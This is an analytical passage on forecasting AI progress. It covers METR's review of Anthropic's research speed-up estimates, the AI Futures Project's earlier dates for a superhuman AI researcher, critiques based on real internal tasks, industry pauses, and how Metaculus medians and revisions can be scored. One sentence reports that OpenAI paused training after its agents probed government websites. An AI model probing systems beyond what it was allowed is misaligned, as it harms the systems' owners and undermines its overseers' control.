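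Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI in its public risk report of August 2026 but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

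Anthropic published numerical estimates over the following weeks. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at at least 1.5, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate of 1.9 was higher than the Haiku figure because it included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic had finished training three of these models between July and October.

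METR's estimate was therefore modestly higher than the figures already public, and all three are close enough that they could describe the same speed-up. It may have affected forecasters more because it was independent than because of the number itself. Before the system cards, though, people outside the company had little evidence. Zvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, fitted to public models until September, also shows no second break. A forecaster whose question resolved on those models could still have been well calibrated.

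### The AI Futures Project's revision

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The figure agrees with METR's two estimates:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026. They calculate that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in July they had estimated that progress on the scenario's measures was about 75% as fast as the scenario predicted. The two results are compatible because the July estimate covers many quantities, while the five-month lead concerns only how much AI speeds up research.

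Kokotajlo and Lifland now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

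They derived dates for the superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extending the trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing ideas | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
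| Existing model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7 speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use data from Anthropic and several use the same estimate of the speed-up. In the last method, the authors ran their existing model many times and kept only the runs that reached a speed-up of about 1.7 in November. Those runs come from an extreme part of the original distribution, and the model had just failed to predict the result. When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

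Filtering also treats the 1.7 as known, although it comes from a noisy measurement and a guess at AI's share. With METR's speed-up of 1.4 for all developers, the same 80% share gives only 1.32. That is just above the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that, according to Zvi, AI risk researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year.

Suppose a forecaster gave a 4% chance to a true speed-up of at least 1.7. She thinks METR had a 60% chance of publishing such a report if the speed-up was that large, and a 10% chance if it was smaller. Seeing the report should multiply her odds by six and raise her probability to 20%. To become nearly certain, she would need much more reliable evidence or a reason to distrust the model that gave the 4%. Lifland and colleagues have some of both, because they used other evidence too and their 4% didn't include their own doubts about the model that produced it.

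They tried changing the model's parameters and structure but did not conclusively find its error. One of their leading explanations concerns AI that is close to automating coding. They argue that if METR is right, each additional ECI point must recently have added more to research speed than the last. A model fitted to earlier data would tend to miss this, much as a trend fitted before April 2024 missed the faster growth in the ECI.

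In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings but now thinks people are updating too quickly. METR's evidence is about automating AI research, but people who expect slower progress usually doubt the next step, from automated research to AI that beats experts at everything. Training AI for other kinds of work may require data that takes time to collect, a possibility METR didn't test. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments, rather than training, is a likely cause of the speed-up. If so, progress could slow again when spending does.

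Zvi expected faster progress before METR's report and changed his forecast less in response to it. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. If his figure is 40% and the AI Futures figure is 60%, either outcome will favour one forecast over the other by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

### Real work inside AI companies

All of these dates assume that benchmark growth carries over to real research. Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that it largely doesn't. From figures published by OpenAI and Google, he estimates that AI can complete real internal tasks 80% of the time if they take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI or 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI estimate includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. Time horizons predicted from ECI scores are 33 times as long as the OpenAI estimate and 41 times as long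 as the Google estimate. The original *AI 2027* forecast was more than 100 times too high.

METR's way of measuring task length explains part of the gap. METR times generally skilled people, while an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applies at OpenAI, the remaining gap is 3.3-fold, or 1.7 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is a delay of about seven months. Naam acknowledges *AI 2027*'s warning that real tasks might turn out differently from METR's.

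His argument about growth matters more than the one about levels. Even a hundredfold gap delays a forecast by a fixed time if real-world horizons double as quickly as benchmark horizons, but the delay keeps growing if real-world horizons double more slowly. At OpenAI, real-world horizons grew much more slowly from June to October, but this is a few months of data from one company, which also changed its method for the November update. Google has published data for only one period, which isn't enough to calculate a growth rate.

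AI's success rate on real tasks can also understate progress, because people give AI harder tasks as it improves. If researchers start by handing over only the easiest one-hour tasks and later add harder ones, the success rate on one-hour tasks can stay flat even as AI does more of the work. Benchmarks avoid this problem by keeping the tasks fixed, but they overrepresent tasks that software can score.

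METR's findings at Anthropic are compatible with Naam's short horizons. If AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, it doesn't need to finish long tasks alone. A model that reliably does a 16-minute job can do many such jobs a day for a researcher. But the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher requires AI to take over the whole process, so slow growth in the length of real tasks it can complete would be a serious reason to doubt that forecast.

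Naam also questions how much of Anthropic's speed-up came from AI. Its public models were partly catching up with competitors, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't determine how much AI contributed. A common set of real tasks, scored monthly by the same method at several companies, would help answer that question.

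### Pauses and forecasts that assume none

AI companies can also change the pace on purpose. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow improvements in AI capabilities, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed government websites, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

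These pauses were short compared with most forecast intervals. At 14 ECI points a year, two weeks without progress sets progress back by about half a point. By mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. The pauses would barely have affected the accuracy of a forecast of the best score by any company, but a forecast that OpenAI would release GPT-6.1 in October would have been wrong.

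If progress halted completely across the industry, growth in the ECI would fall from 14 points a year to zero. The ECI would then move outside a forecast interval of 4 points on either side after three and a half months, the same time it would take if growth doubled.

The AI Futures Project's 2027 dates assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". This is reasonable for a group that is calling for a pause and wants to show what will happen if nobody acts. But if a substantial slowdown occurs, the forecast no longer applies, and the absence of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will not be evidence for or against it. The forecast therefore cannot be scored for the years in which people took the warning seriously. Nobody has defined "substantial", so forecasters and critics may later disagree about whether a two-month pause at one company counts.

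A subtler problem is that a slowdown is more likely when AI is advancing quickly. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a fast world, in which a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 unless companies slow down, and a 50% chance of a slow world, in which it won't arrive in 2027 whether or not they slow down. Companies slow down 60% of the time in the fast world and 10% of the time in the slow one.

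| | Fast world | Slow world | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies slow down | 30% | 5% | 35% |
| They don't | 20% | 45% | 65% |

If nothing could make companies slow down, the AI would have a 50% chance of arriving in 2027. But companies don't slow down in 65 of every 100 cases, and the AI arrives in 2027 in only 20 of those 65, or 31%. A forecaster who says "50%, assuming no slowdown" may mean the first probability, and she would be right. But her forecast can be scored only in the cases without a slowdown, where she will look overconfident.

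Forecasters can avoid much of this by defining a slowdown in advance and stating three probabilities: that it will happen, that the AI will arrive if it does, and that the AI will arrive if it doesn't. In the example, assuming a slowdown would rule out the AI arriving in 2027, these are 35%, 0% and 31%. Together they give an overall chance of 20%, which can be scored whether or not the slowdown happens.

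Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that well-known AI forecasters earned their reputations on technical questions. In Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, for example, most of the technical predictions held up, but most of the political ones didn't. If political and corporate decisions increasingly determine the pace of AI, a good record of predicting benchmark results will be a weaker guide to how accurate a forecaster's timelines are.

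### Metaculus medians and the revision test

Metaculus asks for the date of the "first general AI system", and its forecasters have to allow for possible slowdowns and pauses. Their median at the end of 2024 was about 2031, according to a review Todd published in March 2025. By 26 July 2026, the median of about 1,900 forecasters was October 2032. The median for a less demanding "weakly general AI" was August 2028 on the same date.

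The median for the more demanding question thus moved later by 10 to 21 months while 19 months passed. This can happen without any bad news. If a forecaster thinks the event has the same chance of happening every month, her median stays the same distance away, so it moves one month later for every month without the event. The crowd's median behaved roughly like that, even though records on many benchmarks rose faster than forecasters had expected during this period. Either most members thought those records were weak evidence about general AI, or other news offset them.

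Augenblick and Rabin's revision test can't show whether this was rational. For a single revision from p to p′, the squared change in probability exceeds the fall in uncertainty by (2p − 1)(p − p′). The probability of arrival by the median date is 50%, so the difference is always zero when that probability is revised. Suppose the crowd's probability of general AI by the end of 2031 fell from 50% to 45%. The squared change is 0.05², or 0.0025, and uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.2475, a drop of 0.0025. The two would also be equal if the probability had fallen to 5%.

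If the probability rose from 50% to 60% before falling to 45%, total movement was 0.0325, or 13 times the fall in uncertainty. Two published medians aren't enough to distinguish this path from a steady decline. The full history of probabilities for one fixed date could be enough, although the crowd's forecast can also move when members join or leave, even if nobody changes their mind.

The size of a revision can be more informative when the starting probability is low. A rational belief that starts at 4% will reach 80% at most one time in 20. If Kokotajlo had held the model's 4% himself and now gave the speed-up 80%, the revision would suggest that the 4% was too confident or that he had overreacted to METR's report, though one such jump could also be bad luck. Repeated large jumps would be much stronger evidence of such errors, but detecting them would require the project to publish its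 probabilities for the same milestone and date in every update.
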